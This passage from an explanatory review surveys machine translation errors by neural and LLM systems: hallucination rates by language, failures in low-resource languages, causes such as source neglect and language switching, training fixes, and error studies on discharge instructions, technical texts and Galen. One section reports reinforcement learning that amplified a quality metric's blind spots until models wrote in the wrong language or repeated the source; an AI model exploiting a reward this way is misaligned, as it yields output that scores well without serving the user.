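The hallucination rate for Chinese was one-twentieth of the rate for Portuguese, although both languages have plenty of training text. The models often wrote Spanish when asked for Portuguese, and Chinese when asked for Japanese, but they seldom wrote Japanese when asked for Chinese. Testing only on Chinese would have suggested that these LLMs almost never hallucinate.

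The rate also varied with text length. It was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, such as headings and labels. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose steadily after that. It isn't clear whether the 0.24 per cent is a share of outputs, which would make it about seven times the average, or of texts, which would make it a little under twice the average. Some of the peak may also come from errors in judging, like the one with small arms, because a heading of a few words can be correct in two related languages. Still, a company translating an app's buttons and menus should probably expect a higher rate than one translating articles.

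### Low-resource languages

HalloMTBench covers only languages with plenty of training text. For others, the evidence comes from smaller studies that measured different things.

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, had Google, Microsoft and five LLMs translate 2,100 sentences, mostly about the pandemic, between English and 36 languages. For the LLMs, they counted an output as a failure if it was blank, said the model couldn't do the task, was in the wrong language or repeated strings of text. When a model failed too often in a language for its translations to be worth scoring, they marked that language "unsupported" for the model.

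The table shows chrF++ scores for translation into English. The metric runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a human translation. Bansal and colleagues treat 45 as the minimum for a usable translation. Dinka is spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri around Lake Chad.

| Language | Google | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
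|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 68.1 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 47.3 | 35.9 | 42.4 | Unsupported |
| Kanuri | 46.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 | Unsupported |
| Dinka | 33.6 | 18.7 | 30.7 | Unsupported |

GPT-5.4 matched Google on Swahili but was far behind it on Kanuri and Dinka. No system produced usable translations into either language. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 for Dinka and 19.3 for Kanuri, and Gemini supported neither. A translation that scores near 20 may share little with the correct one beyond common sequences of letters.

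Bansal and colleagues treat LLM scores below 5 on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap, as a sign of hallucination. That is plausible for Dinka, but BLEU can't distinguish an invented sentence from a clumsy one. Some dedicated translation systems have also scored below 5, including Google's into Dinka (4.5 in 2025) and Microsoft's into Eritrean Tigrinya (3.4 in 2023). BLEU also tends to give lower scores to translations into languages that build long words from many parts, because one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong. The scores show that these translations are unusable, but not how many of them are hallucinations.

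The Kurdish result is much clearer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite translated all the sentences into Sorani instead of Kurmanji, which is a hallucination rate of 100 per cent by Wu and colleagues' definition. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did produce Kurmanji, and scored 42.1 against Google's 44.4. GPT-5.4 could read Kurmanji, since its translations from Kurmanji into English scored 63.2, almost the same as Google's 63.6, but it wrote in the wrong variety. A reader of Kurmanji would notice this immediately, but an aid worker who reads neither variety might not. Newer models have appeared since, and the Gemini and Claude models in this test were small, cheap ones, so the results don't show what the strongest LLMs can do now.

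An LLM can also translate into the right language but invent some of the words. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) counted non-existent Irish nouns and verbs in translations by GPT-4 and its smaller Mini version, both now old. The texts were two technology articles and a TED talk on synthetic life, 225 sentences in all. GPT-4 invented 21 words and Mini invented 52.

Many of the invented words follow the rules of Irish grammar. For "we sequenced", GPT-4 added a correct past-tense ending to *sraith*, the Irish noun for a series, to make *shraitheamar*. It also turned the English verb "tend" into *tendeann*. An Irish reader might guess what these words mean, and a learner could easily mistake them for real ones.

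Castilho and colleagues report 0.86 invented words per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 2.14 for Mini. But their token counts average about 108 per sentence, which is far too many for words and looks more like a count of characters. The rate per sentence is more reliable: GPT-4 invented one word in every 11 sentences, and Mini one in every four or five.

These rates don't apply to Irish translation in general, because the researchers chose technical texts after a pilot test on general news produced no invented words. When a translation left English words in place, they told the model to try again and translate those words, which may have led it to invent words. Their definition also differs from the others, since none of Wu and colleagues' four types covers an invented verb in an otherwise faithful sentence.

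For Filipino, by contrast, we know the number of hallucinations but not the number of translations. *FilBench* counted 19 hallucinations by hand among 100 failed outputs from GPT-4o, but that number depends on the definition. In one example of a hallucination, another model translated a sentence about a book that becomes harder to understand the more one reads it, and added the idea of danger. *FilBench* classes a translation of "Tom winked at Mary" that wasn't in Filipino as a failure to follow instructions, but Wu and colleagues would call it a hallucination. They might also count many of the 47 overlong outputs, which often continued with invented text, so under their definition hallucinations could be a large majority of the failures.

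GPT-4o's overall hallucination rate depends on how often it failed. At 19 hallucinations per 100 failures, the rate would be 1.9 per cent if it had failed on a tenth of its translations and 9.5 per cent if it had failed on half.

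## Why do models invent, drop or switch language?

Models tend to invent text when the words they have already written influence the next word more than the source does. Researchers have measured this in NMT systems, and have sharply reduced hallucinations by making word choice depend more on the source. Switching language seems to have a partly different cause, because a word in the right language is usually among the model's top candidates, but the model picks one in the wrong language. Researchers have explained omissions and ordinary mistranslations much less well.

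### Measuring how much the source matters

An NMT decoder can rely too heavily on the words it has already written. After "The staff were very friendly and", "helpful" is a likely next word in English, whatever the source is about. A decoder that starts this way can therefore write a fluent hotel review instead of translating a German sentence about opening the windows. Loops can start in the same way, because repeating a phrase makes another repetition more likely.

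Researchers test this idea by dividing the credit for each word between the two inputs. At step t, every source token xᵢ and every earlier target token yⱼ gets a share R, and the shares add up to 1:

Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1

The first sum is the source contribution. When a system writes "fever" for *Fieber*, the source might get 0.7 and the earlier English words 0.3. For "helpful" in the hotel sentence, the source might get only 0.2. The source contribution for the whole translation is the average over all its words.

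The shares are computed from the network's internal calculations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the predicted word and works backwards, dividing the credit among the neurons of each layer while keeping the total constant. ALTI+, the detector used for the 2023 hallucination rates for M2M-100, treats each layer's output as a sum of pieces, one per token, and measures how much each piece adds. Attention weights are simpler to read off but can be misleading. According to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the language tag receives 40 to 45 per cent of the attention in Meta's NLLB-200 model, although it contains none of the sentence's content.

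Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on the 3,415 German–English translations that professional translators had labelled for Guerreiro and colleagues. They set each detector to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations, then calculated what share of the flagged translations were hallucinations.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached only |
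|---|---|---|
| The system's own confidence | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ (source contribution) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE (quality estimation) | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE (compares meaning across languages) | 25.9% | 70.3% |

ALTI+ was very good at finding translations with no connection to the source. But for hallucinations in general, it was barely better at this setting than flagging every translation, which would score about 9 per cent. Dale and colleagues suggest that the averaging causes this, because a half-invented sentence still contains many words with a normal source contribution.

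Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, came to a different conclusion. They damaged English sentences with misspellings, changed capitals or an inserted word, and collected 2,200 cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. Source contribution, measured with LRP, was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. Earlier evidence that it is low in hallucinations came from forcing a system to continue random target text, which may not resemble how a system normally behaves.

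The clearer difference was in which source words contributed. In a good translation of the sentence about Ms Keller, the credit would move from *Frau Keller* to *Jungen* to *Tabletten* as the English proceeds. In a hallucination, it stays on the same few source words, often near the beginning, through almost every step. Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector with fewer than 400 parameters. On natural hallucinations, it reached an F1 of 0.81 for German–English and 0.86 for English–Chinese. Removing the measure of how little the credit moves lowered F1 by about 0.3. Those test sets contained many hallucinations, but among 10,000 ordinary news sentences, nine of the detector's 20 most confident detections were correct.

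The two studies used different measures and examined different hallucinations, so it remains unclear whether the total source contribution falls when a system hallucinates. Both found that a hallucinating system uses the source abnormally. Detecting this shows only that abnormal use accompanies hallucination, so an experiment that changes how the system uses the source is better evidence of cause.

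Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, ran such an experiment. Their method looks for a translation that is probable given the real source but improbable given a random one. In its simplest form, the score for each word is

P(word | real source) ÷ P(word | random source)

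The method scores a word by dividing its probability with the real source by its probability with a random one. If "helpful" has a probability of 0.9 with either source, it scores 1, but if "windows" has a probability of 0.05 with the real source and 0.001 with the random one, it scores 50. Across 57 translation directions and two multilingual NMT models, the method cut repetitive hallucinations by 75 to 92 per cent and translations with almost nothing in common with a human one by 67 to 83 per cent. Most of these failures must therefore have been text to which the model would also have given a high probability with some other source.

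### Bad and memorised training pairs

Models can start to neglect the source text during training. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* links hallucinations on altered sentences to memorisation. A few training pairs follow no pattern found in the rest of the data, so a network can only memorise them. A small change to the source sentence of such a pair is especially likely to produce a hallucination.

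Mismatched sentence pairs in the training data can cause hallucinations on unaltered text. If the same English sentence is paired with many unrelated German ones, the system can learn that it is a likely translation of almost anything. This may be why the sentence about friendly hotel staff appears so often in the labelled data, although that is a guess about one system's training set. Some patterns of mismatch led to detached output and others to repetitive output.

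Two common ways of making extra training data can spread hallucinations. In back-translation, an existing system translates ordinary text to create new sentence pairs. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's translations. In both cases, the second system trains on the first one's hallucinations, and the 2021 experiments found that this amplified them.

### Losing track of the task

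When an LLM translates, it has to follow an instruction as well as the source text. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined attention heads, the separate attention operations inside each layer. Some heads focused on source words and others on signals of the task, such as the name of a language or a colon. Switching off the most important heads made translation worse.

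If the task signals have too little effect, the LLM may do something other than translate the text. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes such failures in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model replied to one English text instead of translating it into Chinese, elaborated on the topic of others, and continued one that it should have translated into Arabic. When the researchers amplified a single internal feature linked with starting a translation, the model translated these texts. These are selected examples from one small model, but the intervention shows that the feature influences whether the model translates.

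Source neglect can't explain refusals, because a model that declines to translate a swear word is responding closely to the source. In another of Vasileva and Sim's examples, a model asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese explained that a fraction needs no translation, then offered a Japanese version anyway. Refusals and explanations like these more plausibly come from the later training that teaches LLMs to converse, explain and decline.

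### Switching language one token at a time

Wrong-language output occurs in both kinds of system. Multilingual NMT models receive a tag naming the target language, and *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) attributes the error to dilution of this tag, which competes for attention with every source token. The paper proposes adding artificial tokens that all carry the target-language label and having the target tokens attend to these instead of directly to the source tokens.

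An LLM can switch language at a single token. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B had a token from the wrong language among its likely next tokens. That token ranked first 57 per cent of the time, and in those cases setting the temperature to 0 would not prevent the switch. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99 per cent of the time. The model had a suitable candidate but gave it too little probability, which suggests that software could prevent many switches by blocking the unwanted languages.

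*Focusing on Language* (2025) studied Mistral-7B, which sometimes wrote English summaries of texts in other languages. With between 1 and 5 per cent of the attention heads associated with English switched off, the model wrote every summary in the right language. The test covered 100 samples in each of five languages, and the result may not hold for translation.

Training may also fail to discourage language switching. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that mixed-language outputs became steadily more probable during ordinary fine-tuning, even though the aim was good output in one language. Adding an explicit penalty for the unwanted language limited the mixing.

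### The token activation study

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, examined models' vocabularies for causes of poor translation. They tested 15 models, four of them reasoning models, on 3,000 sentences in each of 22 language pairs. COMET scores were lower for pairs without English, and dropped for most LLMs on Arabic–Hebrew, English–Tamil and Khmer–English.

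They then calculated a token activation rate for each language and model:

rate = distinct tokens in a sample of the language ÷ tokens in the model's vocabulary

For example, Qwen3-4B's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, used only 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in its vocabulary (1.63 per cent) for the Arabic sample.

Despite its name, the rate depends only on the tokenizer and the sample, so two models with the same tokenizer get the same rate on the same sample, however well they translate. Qian and Scherrer use it to estimate how much of a language the training data contained, which few developers disclose. Its rank correlations with the published figures for two models were 0.77 and 0.67. The estimate is still rough. English made up 82.5 per cent of the data for one of these models, EuroLLM, but had a lower rate than Italian, which made up 6 per cent.

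The correlation between the rate and COMET scores was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, where it was 0.32. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about a third of the variation. Distance between languages also mattered, since Chinese–French scored lower than French–Italian although all three languages have high rates.

Qian and Scherrer also counted the tokens that the reasoning models generated before translating. The models tended to reason longer when the target language had a low rate, but the correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Qian and Scherrer interpret the extra reasoning as compensation for a poorly represented language. The results for the two Qwen3 models fit this interpretation, since their scores improved most on the pairs where they reasoned most (correlations of 0.57 and 0.79). DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the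 opposite pattern (−0.98), and the correlation was close to zero for K2-Think-V2 and Olmo-3-7B-Think.

The study explains little about language switching or runaway output because it counts neither. Qian and Scherrer chose the prompt that produced the cleanest translations, to minimize the effect of stray text on the scores. Long reasoning is also different from a translation that never ends. A vocabulary with few Tamil tokens could contribute to both language switching and runaway output, because the tokenizer would split Tamil words into many pieces and the model could make an error at each extra step. The correlations are compatible with this idea but don't test it, and Qian and Scherrer say they have not established causes.

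### Does reinforcement learning increase language mixing?

Based on the wrong-language errors in HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, amplifies language mixing. They report that DeepSeek-V3 made such errors with Arabic, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, had a failure rate of 87.9 per cent on Vietnamese. For Qwen3-Max, they report failure rates of 85.7 per cent on Russian and 83.3 per cent on Arabic.

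This is weak evidence. The DeepSeek comparison is between one model's trouble with Arabic and another's with Vietnamese, and Qwen3-Max is not compared with an earlier version. It is also unclear what the percentages are percentages of. DeepSeek-V3, the supposed "base" model, had already been trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings.

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation. The four models that supplied the benchmark's texts came from different companies, yet all tended to confuse similar languages. They substituted Chinese for Japanese much more often than for Korean, which has its own script. This shared pattern suggests that similarity between languages in the training data matters more than any one training method.

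Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, provide better evidence about reinforcement learning, but for mathematics rather than translation. They gave models 500 problems in Chinese and counted the answers that switched between Chinese and English at least once, ignoring mathematical notation.

| Model | Training | Answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|
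| Qwen2.5-32B | General text only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instructions and human ratings added | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning for correct answers added | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | The same, in a newer release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions and human ratings | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 27.1% |

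Li and colleagues think models switch languages because this training rewards only the final answer and nothing discourages switching before it. Answers that switched were also more often correct, so the training reinforced them. In a separate model, switching increased as training went on. When the researchers blocked English in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

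R1-Zero doesn't fully fit this account. It switched less than R1 despite having no reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues think this may be because they chose the most probable token at each step. The amount of English in the training data also seems to matter, since the reasoning models switched into Chinese in fewer than 1 per cent of their answers to English problems. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) still describes the mechanisms as poorly understood.

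Li and colleagues measured language switching in models' reasoning, whereas a wrong-language translation is an error in the final output. A model could switch between English and Chinese while reasoning and still produce a good Japanese translation. They did not test whether switching during reasoning makes errors in the final translation more likely.

The design of the reward can directly cause a model to answer in the wrong language. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning that uses a quality estimation metric as the reward. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about the safety of gymnasts into Chinese. MetricX, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes not having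 to worry. Training on these scores does not discourage such outputs, and the paper found that it amplified the metric's blind spots until, in some language directions, the model repeated the source text.

They then kept the reinforcement learning but changed the reward. An output in the wrong language got −25. Any other output got its MetricX score plus a bonus for matching words between source and translation. The bonus falls if the translation adds or omits content. Models trained this way wrote in the requested language more often than before training. For one of them, LLaMAX3-8B, an LLM judge's average score rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Reinforcement learning can therefore make output in the wrong language more or less common, depending on what it rewards.

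### Training a model against its own hallucinations

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) applied it to ALMA-7B-R, an LLM built on Llama 2 and already tuned for translation. They built the pairs without human translators:

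1. The model translated between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages: Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.
2. A program that compares meaning across languages flagged likely hallucinations. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97 per cent of a flagged Chinese set and 87 per cent of a German one.
3. The model generated 40 new translations of each affected sentence, and a second program, LaBSE, chose the one closest in meaning to the source.
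4. If the new translation passed the first program's check, it became the preferred half of a pair and the hallucination became the rejected half.

This gave about 16,600 pairs of preferred and rejected translations. Training then raised the probability of the preferred translation and increased the gap in probability between the two. On 500,000 new sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127 to 0.005 per cent, a 96 per cent reduction.

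The average COMET score for general quality fell slightly at first, from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in the preference pairs that the model's developers had originally used for general quality brought it back to 81.6 without raising the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate also fell from 0.273 to 0.030 per cent for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data.

Tang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the training separately. Training only on the good translations left the rate at 0.078 per cent. Training only on the contrast between good and bad raised it to 3.556 per cent, because translation into Russian collapsed. Training the model against its own failures was therefore essential, but it worked only in combination with good examples. This agrees with the finding that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't discourage mixed-language output. The experiment doesn't show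 why ALMA hallucinated, since training can reduce hallucinations without removing their original cause.

Most of the hallucinations were repetitions. Tang and colleagues put the share at 60 to 80 per cent, though their figures by language range from 58 per cent for Icelandic to 86 per cent for Chinese. The same English sentence rarely led to hallucinations in more than one language. Of the 2,178 sentences that did so in Chinese, no more than 17 also did so in any one of the other languages. Quotation marks were a significant trigger for Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not for German or Icelandic.

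The 96 per cent cut may not apply to stronger LLMs, which often hallucinate in other ways. Most of GPT-4o mini's hallucinations in HalloMTBench, for example, were in the wrong language. A detector that compares meaning across languages would probably not flag an accurate Spanish translation when the user had asked for Portuguese, so the training pairs might not include such errors.

### Omissions, small additions and mistranslations

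NMT systems can omit content because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole translation. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a complete eight-token translation scores 0.17 and a four-token fragment scores 0.41. A beam search that compares whole translations can therefore favour the fragment, so developers usually correct for length. This can't explain omissions by an LLM that picks one token at a time without comparing whole translations. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a training reward that overlooks missing content could contribute, but they didn't measure how many LLM omissions come from this.

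The source-contribution account is harder to test on small additions. When an LLM turns "a view of the sea" into "a breathtaking view of the sea", the surrounding words in the translation make the extra word likely, much as in the hotel sentence. But one added word hardly changes the average source contribution over the whole translation. Researchers would have to check whether the contribution drops at that word, and these studies didn't do so for LLMs.

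These accounts mostly don't explain ordinary mistranslations. A system that writes "pressed an eye shut" has used the German words but chosen the wrong meaning. In Dale and colleagues' data, the source contributions of translations with ordinary errors were distributed much like those of correct translations. Preference optimisation also helped less with milder errors. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold to include them, preference optimisation cut the rate by 75 per cent (from 1.067 to 0.271 per cent) instead of 96. The most relevant finding here for subtle errors of meaning is only a correlation between translation quality and how well the training data covers a language.

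## What errors appear in medical, technical and ancient texts?

Specialised texts contain many words that are rare in ordinary writing, and translation systems often get those words wrong. Experts found that wrong terms were among the most common errors of nearly every system in technical and ancient texts. Omissions were much rarer, except in one model, but an omission can do as much harm as a wrong drug name. Medical researchers have mostly measured the likely harm to patients instead of counting types of error. Their results depend more on the target language than on whether the translation came from an LLM or a commercial service.

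### Hospital discharge instructions

Discharge instructions are the written advice that patients take home from hospital, such as which medicines to take and when to call a doctor. In several studies, bilingual judges scored the severity of translation errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect), and the researchers treated scores of 3 or lower as clinically significant. An MQM annotator, by contrast, asks whether an error could mislead a reader, without considering what the reader might then do. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, illustrate the scale with these errors:

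| Score | Expected effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | "Nasogastric tube" became "test tube" |
| 1 | Harms the patient | A sentence about taking rescue medicines disappeared |
| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, became unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear | "Lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" |
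| 5 | None | "On-call" disappeared from a doctor's title, next to the phone number |

Two of the six errors are omissions, at opposite ends of the scale. A patient still has the phone number if the translation leaves out "on-call", but may not take rescue medicines if it leaves out the sentence about them.

Most comparisons of ChatGPT with Google Translate on such texts used GPT-4 or an earlier model and an NMT version of Google Translate. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two systems with professional translators on 20 standardised instructions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both systems scored about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, 33.3 per cent of the ratings of ChatGPT's translations indicated a clinically significant error, compared with 23.3 per cent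 for Google Translate and 8.3 per cent for the professionals.

Those percentages are consistent with 60 ratings for each source, which would mean 20 bad ratings for ChatGPT and 14 for Google Translate. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but both were clearly worse than the professionals.

Other studies differ on which system is better. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both systems translated at least 90 per cent of the Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT was generally more accurate, especially in Chinese and Russian, and the potential for clinical harm was 6 per cent or less. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, apparently an early report of the same work, used 50 real instructions and reports Chinese accuracy of 94.6 per cent for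 GPT and 89.5 per cent for Google Translate.

The older GPT-3.5 did worse than Google Translate in Vietnamese. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024) reports that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2 per cent of the sentences in a set of urology instructions, compared with 10.6 per cent for Google Translate. ChatGPT was much better in Spanish, and both were poor in Russian.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant, with Google Translate and ChatGPT-4. The paper was published in April 2026, but the translations were collected in September 2024. One professional medical translator per language judged four short instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, without knowing which tool had produced each version.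 Google Translate and Copilot each had potentially harmful passages in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. ChatGPT-4 had none in either language, and no tool had any in Vietnamese.

The difference between three bad translations out of 12 and none out of 12 could easily be chance. Copilot uses an LLM and still made harmful errors, many of them acronyms that it mistranslated or left unexplained. Emergency doctors' abbreviations are a kind of rare term, and a patient is unlikely to guess what they stand for.

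### What happened with real hospital texts

Martos and colleagues tested Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's NMT service, on instructions that doctors at Seattle Children's Hospital had issued, which are messier than standardised ones. They had also tried an LLM on two instructions per language, but the hospital's language staff preferred the NMT output, and its informatics leaders worried that an LLM would hallucinate.

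They split 34 instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators who didn't know where each translation came from scored every section. The table shows how often they found a clinically significant error.

| English to | Azure, sections | Professionals, sections | Azure, whole instructions | Professionals, whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
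| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Spanish result agrees with the ChatGPT studies, and the Somali one is by far the worst in this group. Although Chinese has plenty of training text, Azure made a significant error in half of the Chinese sections, compared with a fifth for the professionals. The professionals' high error rate may mean that the scoring was strict or that the hospital's instructions are hard to translate, so these rates aren't comparable with the 6 per cent that Kong and colleagues report. The gap between Azure and the professionals is more reliable, because the same translator scored both versions of each instruction.

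A hospital that wants to know how many patients would take home a significant error needs the rates for whole instructions.

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, tested a newer LLM, GPT-4o, but not Google Translate. GPT-4o translated 20 real instructions into six languages, and 12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers rated the results. It did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its overall quality in Armenian averaged 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for professional translators. In Bengali, which researchers usually group with the languages that have little digital text, it scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5, so the amount of text available online doesn't always predict translation quality.

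US rules require a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential, and Brewster and colleagues (2025) also tested this arrangement. Professional linguists corrected GPT-4o's output, which raised the Armenian score to 3.9, above the score for translating from scratch. Correcting took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. In Armenian, the language where GPT-4o scored lowest, correcting saved only 1.8 minutes (11.2 compared with 13.0).

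### Scientific abstracts and cybersecurity

The medical studies show how serious the errors are but give little detail on their types. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* gives that detail for DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, three commercial systems that its researchers classify as NMT. The systems translated abstracts of natural language processing papers from English into French, and annotators marked 24 machine translations.

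| | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology errors per text | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Share of all errors | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| Rank of "MT hallucination" | Not in the top ten | Not in the top ten | Seventh |
| Rank of omission | Not in the top ten | Not in the top ten | Not in the top ten |

The first two rows imply about 10 errors per text for DeepL, 14 for Systran and 23 for eTranslation. Terminology therefore makes up a smaller share of eTranslation's errors only because eTranslation makes so many other errors. It was also the only system with hallucinations. The annotation guide defines these as output disconnected from the source and lists wrongly grouped words as a possible cause, so the label probably covers misread phrases as well as whole invented sentences.

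Two groups then corrected the translations. One consisted of specialists in natural language processing, whom the researchers encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The other was a mix of translators, linguists and translation students. The specialists' corrected versions contained 131 errors and the mixed group's contained 190. The mixed group left 131 of the machine's errors unchanged, nearly twice as many as the specialists (68). Someone who doesn't know the field can miss a wrong term because the sentence around it is good French.

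Omission ranked third among the errors in the specialists' versions but wasn't in the top ten for any of the three systems. The specialists may have deliberately cut phrases they considered dispensable in their own abstracts. They may also have corrected most of the other errors but overlooked missing content, which would move omission up the list. The ranking is consistent with both explanations.

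Scores from the automatic metric COMET rose by less than a point after editing, while scores based on human annotation rose by 26 points out of 100 for the specialists and 16 for the translators.

Richter and Vrgoč, in *Is AI Better at Translating Specialized Language than NMT?*, compared Google Translate with an LLM by translating the English and French versions of part of a NATO cybersecurity curriculum into Croatian. They call the LLM "GPT-54" and describe it as OpenAI's newest public model, so it was probably GPT-5.4. One experienced translator marked the errors, and a terminologist checked them.

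| Error | Google, from English | GPT, from English | Google, from French | GPT, from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | 16 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| Poor word choice | 13 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Omission | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Awkward style | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar | 45 | 48 | 52 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 71 | 96 | 74 |

GPT made fewer errors than Google Translate when translating from either language. Richter and Vrgoč also give totals without the last category, which they consider less important. For translation from English, they report 30 errors for GPT, but their counts add up to 23, against 35 for Google Translate, so GPT's lead there was larger than they state. Only Google Translate used terms inconsistently.

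Many of these errors were mild. Some of the wrong terms differed from the official Croatian terms only in form, much as "security of information" differs from "information security". Many of the omissions were abbreviations left unexplained in Croatian, such as APT for "advanced persistent threat", or names of organisations left in English. An MQM annotator might not count either as an omission, because the source content is still there. GPT's higher omission count from French is therefore weak evidence that it drops content. The difference of four omissions could also be chance, since the comparison used one short document and one annotator.

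### Galen's drug recipes

The clearest evidence that rare terms make errors more severe comes from Ancient Greek. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, which explains a theory of bodily qualities and has two recent English translations, and ten came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

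At least two specialists examined each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then agreed on every error. They used a version of MQM that restores the critical level, at 25 penalty points, and keeps the usual penalties for minor and major errors. The score is

100 − (penalty points ÷ number of words) × 100

In a 300-word translation, one critical error therefore takes off 8.3 points.

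| | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 170 | 265 |
| Minor errors | 103 | 105 |
| Major errors | 33 | 58 |
| Critical errors | 5 | 57 |
| Terminology errors | 74 | 198 |
| Additions | 8 | 9 |
| Omissions | 4 | 5 |
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |

The three models made 5 critical errors in *On Mixtures* and 57 in the drug recipes, while the number of minor errors hardly changed. GPT-5 made 24 critical errors in the recipes, Claude 18 and Gemini 15, compared with 4, 0 and 1 in *On Mixtures*. Three-quarters of all errors in the recipes concerned terminology. Of the 57 critical errors, 20 were in the names of minerals, 15 in the names of plants and 7 in descriptions of what a drug does.

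Scholars still dispute the meaning of some of these Greek terms. Others have a standard English equivalent that a specialist would know, but the models mistranslated those too or just wrote the Greek word in English letters.

Zainaldin and colleagues measured rarity as the share of each passage's vocabulary that appears fewer than 50 times in a collection of 10 million words of mostly literary Greek. In the drug recipes, the correlation between this share and the score was −0.97, largely because of two passages. Rare words made up 41 and 43 per cent of their vocabulary, compared with 24 per cent or less in every other passage, and their average score was 33.8. Without them, the correlation falls to −0.71, and the remaining eight passages average 91.4, close to *On Mixtures*. A sharp drop in scores at some level of rarity fits the data at least as well as a steady decline, but ten passages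 are too few to say where that level is.

The models may also have seen the published translations of *On Mixtures* during training. Zainaldin and colleagues think this probably helped somewhat. It can't be the main explanation, because most of the untranslated recipes scored nearly as well.

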